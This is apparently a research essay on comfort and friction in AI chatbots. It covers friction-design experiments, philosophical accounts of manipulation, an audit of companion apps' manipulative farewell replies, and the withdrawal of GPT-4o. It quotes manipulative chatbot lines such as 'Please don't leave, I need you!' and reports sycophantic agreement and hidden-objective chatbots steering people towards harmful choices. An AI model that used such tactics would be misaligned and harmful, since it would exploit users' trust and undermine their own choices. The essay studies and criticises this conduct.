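Engage-to-unlock users sent an average of 7.7 prompts, compared with 3.4 for users of the ordinary chatbot, and AI text made up 27% of their essays instead of 47%. They spent about five minutes longer writing and five minutes less judging the passages, so the two tasks together took no longer. They reported more effort, but no significantly greater frustration or disruption. Users had responded less favorably to the harsher designs of 2021. The friction didn't significantly improve people's overall accuracy in judging the passages, but they were better at naming the type of error once they had spotted one.

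The reasons for these results are less clear. The time-matched group copied about as little AI text as the engage-to-unlock group, so a delay with a coach may be enough to reduce copying. Su and colleagues suggest that people who engage with a task early need less time to judge related material later. But that doesn't explain why people who wrote without any AI, and so did all their own thinking, took 21 minutes over the passages, compared with 17 for the engage-to-unlock group. The coach can't be the whole explanation either, because the time-matched group also had one and took 20 minutes. That group joined the study later, so the comparison with it wasn't randomised, and because of a timer fault, 14 of its 94 members never received their scheduled unlock.

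In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tested six ways of adding friction to each exchange with a chatbot. The 24 participants each wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words, one with each design, one with an ordinary chatbot and one alone. They rated how strongly they felt the writing was their own, and later tried to recall it and pick out one of their own sentences from a list. Their ownership ratings averaged 2 out of 5 with the ordinary chatbot.

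| Design | What the user had to do | Gain in ownership | Memory better than with ordinary chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elenchus | Respond to questions, as the chatbot gave no answers | 2.25 | Recall and recognition |
| Think Multiplier | Write at least 20 words to get a reply about half as long | 1.92 | Recall |
| Less is More | Work with one sentence per reply | 1.38 | Recall and recognition |
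| Timer Lockout | Uncover the reply again every 15 seconds | 1.21 | Recall |
| User Echo | Write a tentative answer before seeing the chatbot's | 1.04 | Neither |
| Hold Reveal | Hold down four keys to read the reply | 1.00 | Recall |

All six designs increased workload and took longer than the ordinary chatbot. On average, they also took longer than writing the paragraph alone, which produced the strongest sense of ownership and the best recall. This is a problem for friction as a compromise because, at least for very short texts, people could have got more of the benefit in less time by writing without the chatbot.

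Users also got around the rules. One padded prompts with strings of repeated letters, and another kept pasting the chatbot's earlier text back in. A participant who had to write 100 words to get 50 back called it "not a good trade-off". The questions in Elenchus helped someone who wanted to think an issue through but frustrated someone who already had an argument and needed facts to support it. Chen and Gero had already rejected longer lockouts because they might feel punitive. Even the designs they kept could exclude some people, since someone with limited use of their hands can't hold down four keys, and 15 seconds is short for a slow reader.

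Dislike of friction may fade with use. According to *Dealing with Desirable Difficulties*, students find techniques that add difficulty most effortful when they are new, and feel less of a struggle with longer practice. Gosline warns that people may stop noticing friction as they adapt to it, so organisations have to keep changing it. The chatbot experiments can't show which is more likely, because each participant encountered friction in only one session.

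People also run into plenty of friction that nobody designed. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* found such friction in 49.7% of the conversations it analysed. In 42% of those cases, the user's vague request and the model's misreading of it had made each other worse. Users usually tried to fix the problem. When they challenged the model's reasoning, 82% of conversations ended productively, but rewording the same request was less successful.

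An AI model made these judgements from the conversations alone, so they can't show what users remembered or could do afterwards. The result about challenges is still relevant to Ruth, because some useful friction comes from users who know enough to object, and she is unlikely to challenge an assistant that keeps telling her she is right.

### Testing friction in emotional conversations

We can learn little from these experiments about evenings like Ruth's. Their tasks had a correct answer or a marking scheme, and the researchers paid participants, which gave them a reason to finish even if they found the interface annoying. Ruth can close the app whenever she likes. A good result is also harder to define for her, since she might do well to ring her friend or to let the friendship end. Friction could also do more harm. A 30-second wait is a minor inconvenience when someone is choosing a substitute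 for rice, but it could feel very long during a panic attack.

A convincing trial would recruit people who already discuss personal problems with an assistant and randomly assign them to one of three equally warm versions of it. The first would behave as usual. The second would ask users to put the other person's side of a quarrel into their own words, or to write the first line of a message, before it offered a draft. The third, a control, would impose the same delay without asking for anything. The trial would have to last months, and researchers would need to offer immediate help to anyone in crisis, whichever version they had.

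The study would mainly measure what participants did away from the assistant: whether they contacted the friend, how the friend thought it went, and how well participants handled a staged disagreement without AI. Researchers would also track loneliness and distress. If Zohar and colleagues are right, people using the more demanding version should feel less soothed at the end of an evening but have more contact with others a few months later. If comfort instead allows people to act, the ordinary version should do at least as well on both measures.

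Researchers would have to report results separately for people who are isolated, disabled or very anxious, because an average gain could hide harm to them. They would also have to follow up with everyone who quit. Otherwise a version that drove away the most distressed users could look successful, because only those who could tolerate it would answer the final survey.

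## The case that comfort gives companies a means of manipulation

A researcher would run that trial to find out whether Ruth rings her friend. The company behind her assistant can also run experiments, but it may care more about whether she opens the app again tomorrow. People who distrust comfort design think such a company can use Ruth's comfort to its own advantage. When she relaxes, she checks less of what she reads, and as she comes to trust the assistant, she gives its suggestions more weight. She also tells it things she would hide from a stranger, so the company can learn what she wants and what frightens her.

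There is some evidence that comfort gives companies a means of manipulation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites earlier studies in which human-like software led people to disclose more data, trust it more and comply with it more readily.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) explains why private information is so useful for steering people. A company that knows someone's worries can choose when and how to approach them, and an app, unlike a billboard, can change what it shows from moment to moment. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements at them, but didn't deny that it could. Facebook would have had to infer these moods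 from posts and pictures, but Ruth types hers out in full.

The strength of the temptation depends on how the company earns its money. Many companion apps rely on advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, and De Freitas and colleagues point out that all three bring in more when people stay longer. The incentive is less clear for a general assistant with a flat monthly fee. The company wants Ruth to renew, but it must pay for the computing power behind every extra hour she spends on the quarrel. If it sold advertisements or took a commission on purchases, that hour would also bring in revenue.

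None of this makes comfort manipulative in itself. A good doctor also puts patients at ease, wins their trust and hears their secrets. Critics need an account of manipulation to say what a company would be doing wrong, and their verdict on Ruth's case will depend on which of the main accounts they use.

### What counts as manipulation

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how they decide, in a way they aren't aware of and couldn't easily discover. Persuasion openly offers reasons, and coercion openly removes options. Suppose the company noticed that Ruth comes back sooner after nights when the assistant takes her side, and set it to take her side more often. This would be manipulation, because she would see the agreement but not the reason for it. If the agreement is only a by-product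 of training on the answers people like, it isn't manipulation, because nobody has intentionally steered her.

On this view, the manipulation also ends once Ruth understands it, because she can then allow for it. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, thinks this can't be right. He borrows an example in which a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York. She cancels the trip out of guilt, although his tactic may be plain to her. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt trips are usually failed attempts to hide something, but this one worked. Klenk adds that if manipulation ends when victims spot it, they seem responsible for preventing it, and governments will find it easier to educate the public than to restrain companies.

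Susser and colleagues think the deepest harm of manipulation is its threat to autonomy, a person's capacity to make their own choices. Critics argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that a manipulated person can still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims online manipulation takes autonomy away has to test whether it does.

Another account, in Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996), looks at what the influence does to the person's mind. It describes belief, desire and emotion as levers that a manipulator can operate. Each has its own ideals. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these ideals, as the manipulator sees them. An obvious guilt trip can therefore be manipulation if the person behind it knows that the guilt is excessive. But the father in Klenk's example thinks his daughter ought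 to feel guilty, so on this account he isn't manipulating her.

The company's engineers may be in the father's position. Ruth may come to believe her one-sided account of the quarrel and feel calmer about it than her own part warrants. If the engineers sincerely think soothing is good for her, they aren't trying to lead her astray. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), some philosophers ask instead whether the mental states that the influence produces are in fact faulty. By that standard, the engineers could be manipulating Ruth even if they mean well.

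The encyclopedia, revised in 2026, also describes Noggle's newer account, on which manipulation works by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty mental state or a choice that someone makes against their own better judgement. The account therefore covers nagging and other pressure that involves no trickery. If Ruth has decided to go to sleep and an offer to polish the draft once more keeps her up, that offer might count as manipulation.

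On Klenk's account, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons for doing so. The manipulator doesn't have to intend to mislead anyone. The company wants Ruth to come back and picks the wording that brings the most people back. If this wording also shows her a good reason to return, that is a coincidence. So the company is manipulating her, even if she knows what it is doing and benefits from it. Klenk first called this carelessness, but he now calls it indifference because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, the earlier word made people think of laziness, and many manipulators plan with great care.

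Klenk's definition covers a lot of comfort design, but it also covers parents who get a small child into bed without explaining why sleep matters. Klenk suspects that manipulation in this sense is often permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar view held by the philosopher Shlomo Cohen. He thinks that calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means, so that people get on better, is manipulation, but he denies that manipulation is typically bad. Critics who use a definition this broad can easily show that Ruth's assistant manipulates her, but they need a separate argument that this is wrong.

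Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, were interested in systems that influence people in ways their designers never planned. They don't offer a single definition. They examine four criteria, and each raises a different question about Ruth:

- **Incentive.** Did influencing people raise the system's reward during training? To find out, researchers can draw a diagram of causes and look for a path from the system's reply to its reward that runs through the user's state of mind. If people give better ratings when they feel soothed, there is such a path. A system may still never learn to exploit it.
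- **Intent.** Does the system behave as if it were planning how its replies will affect its objective? This is a question about behaviour and assumes nothing about consciousness. Researchers could make soothing stop earning approval and see whether the system switched to another way of influencing people.
- **Covertness.** How much does Ruth not know about the way the system is influencing her? She may know that it is friendly without knowing how the company trained it.
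- **Harm.** Would she have been better off without this influence? That depends on whether she would otherwise have rung her friend or lain awake.

Carroll and colleagues find a difficulty with each criterion. A system can have an incentive to manipulate people without ever doing it. A definition that doesn't require intent would count a single accidental harmful reply as manipulation, but researchers haven't agreed on how to measure intent. Covertness seems necessary to them, but they can't say how unaware a person must be for the influence to count as covert. People with different values will also disagree about which changes in a person are harmful.

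The accounts differ most when nobody intended the effect:

| Account | Agreement is an unplanned result of training | Company chooses agreement because it brings Ruth back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Not manipulation, because nobody intended it | Manipulation, if Ruth couldn't easily find out |
| Faulty mental states (Noggle, 1996) | Not manipulation, because nobody is trying to lead her astray | Manipulation, if staff know that it misleads her |
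| Indifference (Klenk) | Depends on whether the system itself can count as having an aim | Manipulation, even if Ruth knows |
| Four criteria (Carroll and colleagues) | An incentive is likely, but the rest needs measuring | The company's purpose is clear, but covertness and harm still need checking |

It would be odd if a company could escape the charge of manipulation just by letting an algorithm choose the wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several ways to avoid this result: dropping the requirement of intent, saying that software manipulates people only in a looser sense, or blaming designers who didn't take enough care to prevent the manipulation. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) allows for a similar approach in law, where a court might look at a system's foreseeable effects, as it does in negligence cases, instead of searching for an intention.

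The negligence approach seems to fit Ruth's case best. Nobody may have planned for the assistant to agree with her so much, but it is now well known that such training tends to produce agreeable models. The effect is hardly accidental if a company has measured it and leaves it alone because users keep coming back.

### Pretended feelings

Another argument doesn't depend on intent. In *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, Bhat and Long (2025) argue that chatbots mislead people simply by sounding as if they care. Emotional plausibility is the illusion that a system understands how the user feels, and emotional truth is the user's recognition that the system isn't sentient. When a chatbot provides a lot of emotional plausibility and does nothing to support emotional truth, they call the result "affective misinformation". The user can come away with the false impression that someone cares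 even if every factual statement in the reply is correct.

To see how common such displays are, one of the two researchers had ten conversations with each of six chatbots in early 2025: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Pi, Character.AI and Replika. Some prompts were neutral and others emotional, such as "I'm feeling lonely". Claude's replies to loneliness included "I'm here for you" and "you matter". Most of the products had human-sounding names or biographies. More worryingly, Character.AI and Replika sometimes gave warm, supportive replies to prompts about violence.

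Bhat and Long also object to text that appears gradually, as if somebody were typing it. They say that the whole answer usually exists almost at once, so the delay is for show. This is their weakest example, because language models produce text piece by piece, and an interface can show each piece as it arrives without faking a delay. The whole audit relies on one person's judgement, and Bhat and Long don't claim that it shows how these features affect users.

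Their remedy is to make chatbots less human and more honest, with interfaces that teach people what the software is as they use it, for example by stating its limits or signalling uncertainty. This needn't make the assistant cold. If it tells Ruth "That sounds painful", it describes her situation, and the description may be right. If it tells her "I've been worrying about you all day", it claims to have felt worry and to have spent the day thinking about her, and it did neither. A designer could rule out the second kind of sentence and keep the first.

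Knowing that a system is artificial does not stop people from responding to it socially, which weakens the usual reply that nobody is fooled. People have responded socially to machines for decades, as Reeves and Nass showed in the 1990s, and voices or turn-taking are enough to prompt this. Bhat and Long themselves describe research in which middle-school students called ChatGPT "supportive" and "understanding" while acknowledging that it was artificial. If emotional truth means recognising that the system is artificial, these students had it and still felt understood.

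This reply is strong against the claim that warm wording always deceives, but it doesn't apply to everyone. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, cite a 2023 survey in which one in five American adults believed some AI systems were already sentient.

Their own study also shows that people can know they are talking to a machine without knowing its goals. For a month, 22 adults chatted with a companion called Day, which they knew was a chatbot. Day had a goal for each conversation, which the researchers at first kept hidden. Some participants felt pushed when Day persistently asked about feelings. When the researchers later revealed the goals and the profiles Day had built of its users, some participants felt empowered and others disenchanted. Yun and colleagues conclude that people can engage with software as a companion while knowing that someone engineered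 it, and that the software should explain its goals and memory whenever users ask.

The reply also doesn't refute the charge of manipulation. If people can't help being polite to software, a company can exploit their politeness without deceiving them.

### How companion apps respond to goodbye

The best evidence of this comes from De Freitas and colleagues, who studied what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, between about 12% and 23% contained a farewell, as did more than 50% of the longest conversations. So an app often gets a clear signal that someone is about to leave.

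The researchers then audited six popular apps, collecting 200 replies to farewells from each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers classified the replies and found emotional manipulation in 59% of PolyBuzz's, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's. Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, had none. The study's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish; including it would lower the figure to 31%.

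The manipulative replies used six tactics. An app could suggest that the user was leaving too soon, hint at something they would miss, claim that leaving would hurt it, press them for an answer, act out holding them back, or carry on as if they hadn't said goodbye.

To test whether these tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to a chatbot named Jessie, which they had built on GPT-4 to resemble a companion app. Participants then picked a goodbye message and sent it. Jessie replied with either an ordinary goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

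In a separate experiment, 1,137 people imagined using a companion app and read either one of the same replies or a neutral one. They rated how likely they were to stop using the app, whether they would speak badly of it, whether the company should be liable and whether it deserved to be sued.

| Tactic | Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies in audit | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
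| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
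| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3% | – | – | – |

The audit shares add up to more than 100% because some replies fell into more than one category. The last column comes from the experiment with the imaginary app, where the neutral reply was "Okay. That's all for now".

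All five replies kept people talking for longer, and the study reports an increase of up to 14 times in the number of messages they sent. The increase is so large partly because hardly anyone wrote anything after an ordinary goodbye. In absolute terms, the most effective reply added about 80 seconds and three or four messages.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages and words after all five replies, as people stayed to tell Jessie off. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effect of any reply. In a review of 250 conversations in which participants had kept writing, participants repeated that they were leaving in 75% and were polite about it in 43%. When Jessie asked one participant, "Don't I matter to you at all?", they answered, "You have been more than enough." Another wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing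 lol".

These experiments don't quite reproduce what happens when users decide to leave, because the researchers told participants when to say goodbye. It is also polite to reply "What is it?" to someone who has one more thing to say, so part of the effect may be people finishing an exchange that the chatbot had reopened. Still, participants used the app for longer without enjoying it more, and a company that judged its product by time spent would have recorded an improvement.

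The backlash varied by tactic. Pretending to restrain the user and claiming to need them each strengthened people's intentions to quit and to criticise the app, and made them more likely to hold the company liable and to think it deserved a lawsuit. Pressing for an answer raised only the intentions to quit and to criticise. "You're leaving already?" slightly raised the sense that the company should be liable, although the researchers describe this tactic as free of such risks in their discussion. "One more thing" had no significant effect on any of the four measures, even though people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

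The hook kept people longest and also harmed the company least. This result doesn't fit the hidden-influence account well, because the replies that people resented most, such as begging them to stay, were hardly hidden. But it also shows why hidden influence is worth worrying about. A company that tracked only usage and cancellations would drop the begging and keep the hook. It could end up using the most effective tactic in the study even if nobody there set out to manipulate users.

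De Freitas and colleagues couldn't tell whether developers had asked for the apps' replies, training had favoured them, or they had emerged from fine-tuning meant for something else. On Character.ai, users create many of the characters, and some may have wanted a possessive one. Flourish shows that a companion app can do without these tactics, but it is only one app, and its purpose and business model both differ from the others'. The researchers think the tactics fit American and European legal definitions of manipulative design.

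### Does rapport make people easier to persuade or sell to?

If comfort lowers people's guard, a manipulative reply should work better after a longer conversation. De Freitas and colleagues tested this with 1,160 people who talked to the chatbot for either five or 15 minutes before saying goodbye. The reply "One more thing" kept people talking much longer than an ordinary goodbye did, and the length of the earlier conversation made no difference. Participants also expected to enjoy continuing about equally, whichever goodbye they received.

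This counts against a simple version of the critics' argument, since the hook worked without rapport. But ten more minutes with a stranger builds very little rapport compared with Ruth's many nights of confiding. Curiosity may also be a poor test, because anyone can be curious about what a stranger is going to say. The researchers tested only the hook, and they acknowledge that guilt and obligation are more likely to depend on a relationship.

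Research describes two effects that a company with something to sell would value. Bhat and Long cite evidence that the more human-like a system is, the more people trust its answers and defer to it when making decisions, even when it is erratic. In the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, warmth made a chatbot seem more useful regardless of its competence.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes research by Sabour and colleagues that comes closer to actual decisions. Chatbots with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional choices, even when the researchers hadn't told the chatbots which tactics to use. This supports Carroll and colleagues' concern that a system can find manipulative methods by itself once given a goal. But the research shows the effect of hidden objectives rather than rapport, since a blunt chatbot with the same objective might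 have been just as effective.

The studies therefore give good support to several parts of the critics' argument, including that warmth increases trust and that chatbots can steer decisions, but they don't show that the steering works because of the warmth. To test that, researchers could have people use either a warm or a plain assistant for several weeks, then have both assistants recommend the same overpriced product in the same words. They would count how many people in each group bought it, and ask the buyers a month later whether they were glad they had.

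### What this means for general assistants

Ruth uses a general assistant, and the farewell study didn't include any. De Freitas and colleagues chose companion apps over products like ChatGPT because companion apps promise an ongoing emotional relationship. Jessie ran on an OpenAI model, but the researchers designed it to sound like a companion and wrote the manipulative replies themselves. We therefore can't learn from the audit or the experiments how ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini respond when someone says good night. Bhat and Long studied all three, but they recorded how warm the chatbots sounded, not whether the chatbots tried to keep people talking.

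Anyone could repeat the audit with general assistants at little cost. A clean result would be reassuring, but the audit might miss the kind of influence that matters to Ruth. Her assistant could say good night politely every time and still draw her back the next evening by agreeing with her.

It might also end its replies with an offer, such as making the latest draft a little gentler. That looks like the "one more thing" hook, since it gives her a reason to stay when she was about to stop, but a helpful assistant would make the same offer to someone who wanted a gentler draft. To tell which it is, researchers would need to know why the company's system makes such offers and whether users are later glad they accepted. As Carroll and colleagues observe of recommender systems, outsiders can rarely study a working product without the owner's permission, and owners have little reason to give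 it when the findings might embarrass them.

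## The case for letting adult users decide

Suppose researchers did get permission, and found that Ruth's assistant agrees with her because agreement brings people back. She might read their findings and keep using it, because she likes talking to it at one in the morning. People who want adults to decide for themselves think she is entitled to. They can object to manipulation as strongly as anyone, since it interferes with people's choices, but they don't want a regulator or a company's safety team to decide how much comfort Ruth may have.

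In their view, comfort doesn't have to improve anyone. People reread favourite novels and ring the cousin who always takes their side, and nobody asks them to prove that it does them good. Outsiders also know too little to judge. Researchers could count Ruth's unsent messages, but they might not know that her friend has let her down before, or that Ruth is slowly deciding to let the friendship go. If she is making a mistake, someone should tell her what she is missing, for example that the assistant tends to agree with the user, and then leave the decision to her.

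John Stuart Mill gave the classic version of this argument in *On Liberty* (1859). He wrote that society may restrain adults to prevent harm to other people, but that a person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". Mill thought people care more about their own well-being than strangers do and know more about their own circumstances. Society interferes on the basis of generalisations, which may be false or may not fit the person concerned. Friends can still argue and plead. Mill allowed an official to pull someone back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time for a warning, since the person doesn't want to fall into the river. If there is only a risk of falling, the official should give a warning and let the person choose.

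The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between soft and hard paternalism, in *Harm to Self* (1986), fits the bridge example. Soft paternalism means stopping people from harming themselves only when their choice isn't substantially voluntary, for example because they are misinformed or severely disturbed, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is voluntary. Hard paternalism also means overriding the free and informed choices of competent adults. Feinberg accepted only the soft kind. He also thought that the more dangerous and irreversible a choice is, the more voluntary it has to be before others should leave it alone.

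The assistant would be giving Ruth information if it told her that it had heard only her side of the quarrel. It would be hard paternalism for the company to make the assistant refuse to discuss it after the tenth night, even though she understood the risks and wanted to go on.

Mill and Feinberg were mainly concerned with laws and social pressure, though. A company that declines to sell flattery isn't forcing anyone, and Ruth can try another product. The argument applies better to companies when customers who leave can't take what they value with them.

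### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Many users felt they were in that position in August 2025, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a model they found unusually warm, from ChatGPT. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, gives most of the dates:

- **13 May 2024:** OpenAI released GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days.
- **7 August 2025:** GPT-5 replaced it, and most users lost access. OpenAI restored it as an option within days, after protests.
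- **September 2025:** OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a different model, whichever one the user had picked. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, later confirmed that the switch could happen in the middle of a chat.
- **29 January 2026:** OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT.
- **13 February 2026:** OpenAI retired it there, though developers could still use a version of it in their own software.

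*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the #keep4o protest. Some users made the case against paternalism. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," and called this a basic right. Another compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent yanking the plate away" and telling a child what it wants. A creative professional described losing the model as losing a business partner without notice.

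Language about rights appeared in 28% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 15% of the others. The difference is partly one of vocabulary, because complaining that a company took away your choice is already close to claiming a right. Loss of choice also doesn't seem to have been the main grievance. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, while Lai's word search found explicit complaints about lost choice in only 72 posts (5%), though it missed some. The posts came from just 381 accounts, so we can't infer from them what most users thought.

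The same post can also support opposite conclusions. One user said that GPT-4o "saved me from anxiety and depression" and was "my everything". Someone who trusts users to judge their own lives will read this as a report of a large benefit, while a critic will read it as a description of dependence. The posts don't include enough about the users' lives to show which reading is right.

Withdrawing GPT-4o may not have been paternalistic, since a company can drop a product without meaning to protect its customers from it. In its January notice, OpenAI (2026) said that it had improved the personality of its newer models, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that it wanted to concentrate on the models most people use. The 0.1% may understate demand, because GPT-4o had come back only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other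 legacy models tomorrow* (2026). If the figure counts everyone who uses ChatGPT, most of those people couldn't have chosen the model. OpenAI may still have acted partly for users' own good, since it had presented GPT-5's lower levels of "unhealthy" emotional reliance as an improvement on GPT-4o.

Switching models during sensitive chats is more clearly paternalistic. The user has chosen a model that is still available, and the company substitutes another because of what the user is talking about.

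OpenAI nevertheless describes its aims in the same terms as the protesters. When it announced GPT-4o's retirement, it also promised a version of ChatGPT for over-18s based on "treating adults like adults". It pointed to new settings that let users choose a friendlier style or adjust the assistant's warmth and enthusiasm. These settings give Ruth real control over tone, but they don't help someone who wanted one particular model, and OpenAI still decides which settings exist.

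### Preferences that use has shaped

The argument for choice relies on Ruth's preferences to justify her use of the assistant. If using the assistant produced those preferences, the justification looks circular. For the same reason, few people would accept a cigarette company's defence that its customers badly want cigarettes.

Philosophers call one version of this problem adaptive preferences. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox's preferences have adjusted, without his noticing, to what he can get, so his lack of interest is a poor reason for keeping the grapes from him. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have used similar reasoning to explain why people living in severe deprivation may say they are satisfied. If Ruth's friend stays silent and everyone else is busy, she may conclude that she never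 much liked long phone calls anyway. A taste can also grow with use when there are plenty of alternatives, and there is some trial evidence that exposure raises later demand.

Defenders of choice can reply that outside influences shape every preference. People come to like coffee, opera and their home town by spending time with them, and the critic's distaste for chatbots has causes too. If influence alone discredited a preference, nobody's preferences would count, so critics need a way to tell bad influences from ordinary ones. The philosopher John Christman proposed asking whether the person would have resisted the process that formed the preference if they had paid attention to it. Ruth could try to answer this if the company told her how its training affects what the assistant says. But she might not answer it well, since someone who has come to need the assistant has a reason to approve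 of how that happened.

Even a clearly adaptive preference may not justify taking anything away. The fox who can't reach the grapes needs a ladder, and taking away the food he can reach wouldn't help him. Zohar and colleagues, who defend friction, would still let an isolated widow have an AI companion.

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) suggests another test, which is whether people want to have the desires they act on. Frankfurt imagines two addicts who both crave a drug. One hates the craving and wishes it didn't move him to act, while the other is glad to have it. The user quoted in the title of Caddy's *'I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits'* (2026) clearly knows what the product is doing, but the remark doesn't show whether this person is glad to have the desire for it or wishes it away. The two kinds of user look the same from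 the outside.

The distinction suggests a kind of help that respects choice. At lunchtime, when she is calm, Ruth could tell the assistant not to discuss the quarrel after midnight. An app that locks at her request is carrying out her own decision, even if she resents it at the time, whereas locking it because a company thinks she should be asleep is paternalistic. But long use could also change what Ruth wants to want. Someone who had become completely devoted to the product would have no wish to limit it, and would pass Frankfurt's test.

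### Consent to effects that take weeks

Ruth can tell within a minute whether a reply soothes her, but she can't tell as quickly whether three months of such replies will make her less likely to ring her friend. If nobody has measured this, nobody could have told her when she signed up. She decides one evening at a time, and decisions that can each be reasonable may together produce a result she would never have chosen. The product can also change while she is using it, as GPT-4o did in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update and then withdrew it because it made the model too flattering.

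One reply is that people make valid choices, such as whom to marry and what to study, without knowing how they will turn out. They need a chance to reconsider as they learn more. The assistant's records would make this easy. After a month it could show Ruth that she had discussed the quarrel on 26 nights, drafted eleven messages and sent none, and ask whether she wanted to change anything. This would tell her more than a reminder that she is talking to software, which she already knows.

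Informing users properly is demanding, though. A company can't tell people how months of use tend to affect them unless it has studied the question and is willing to publish bad results. Feinberg's sliding standard gives some idea of how much to require. A brief warning is enough for a mild risk that Ruth can undo by closing the app. If studies found that a design often caused people to lose friends, the company should have to make sure users understood that risk before they started using it.

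Users must also be able to leave. One #keep4o user, whose companion was called Rui, wrote that "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". People who feel this way can't simply move to a competitor. Lai suggests that companies offer archives, optional access to old models, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model.

### Children and people in crisis

Mill excluded children from his harm principle, and soft paternalism allows others to step in when someone is too distressed to choose. Defenders of adult choice can therefore accept strong protection for children and for people in crisis. The practical problem is identifying them without imposing the same protections on everyone else.

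OpenAI switches models for what Turley called "sensitive and emotional topics", a category much wider than suicidal crisis. Ruth's quarrel might fall into it. She is upset, but she can still decide whom to talk to. A defender of the policy can answer that software will sometimes miss a crisis and sometimes detect one that isn't there, and that missing a suicidal person is far worse than annoying Ruth. This is a good argument for acting on weak evidence of danger, but the action can be small. The assistant could ask Ruth whether she is safe, which would be a small inconvenience, and then go back to the model she had chosen.

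Age raises the same difficulty. OpenAI has introduced software that predicts whether a user is under 18, and any such system will sometimes mistake an adult for a child. People also disagree about how far to restrict the children it identifies correctly. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the social media law because it would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences". Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the law, said parents can't compete with the engineering.

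### How lawmakers have limited choice

Xin Yanyan (2026) compares Chinese and American rules in *Value Embedding and Procedural Defence* and argues that they start from different assumptions about users. The American state laws let adults decide what kind of intimacy they want with an AI and bear the consequences, and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide and self-harm. The Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and asks designers to build in social values. Xin was describing a draft of the Chinese rules, but the description still fits the final version.

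| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Informs users | Protects minors | Forbids a design to everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Applies since February 2025 | No; other articles do | Bans harmful exploitation of vulnerability due to age | Yes, harmful manipulative or deceptive techniques |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed on 11 November 2026; not law | Mainly offers controls, such as switching off addictive features | Would ban gambling tactics aimed at them | Would ban some manipulative design |
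| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Yes, if they might mistake the chatbot for a person | Yes | No comforting style, but chatbots need a crisis protocol |
| California SB 1119 | Signed on 10 September 2026; main duties start in July 2027 | Yes, children | Yes, in detail | Not if the operator determines users' ages |
| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | Yes, at the start and every three hours | No special rules | No comforting style, but companions need a crisis protocol |
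| China's Interim Measures | In force since 15 July 2026 | Yes, with reminders every two hours | Yes | Yes, including some kinds of excessive pleasing |

The EU AI Act bans techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies whether the impairment is the technique's purpose or only its effect. Someone who accepts soft paternalism can support most of the ban, because it concerns decisions that aren't fully voluntary. It would be hard to use against Ruth's assistant, because a regulator would have to show that its agreeing with her had distorted her decisions and that a stalled friendship was significant harm.

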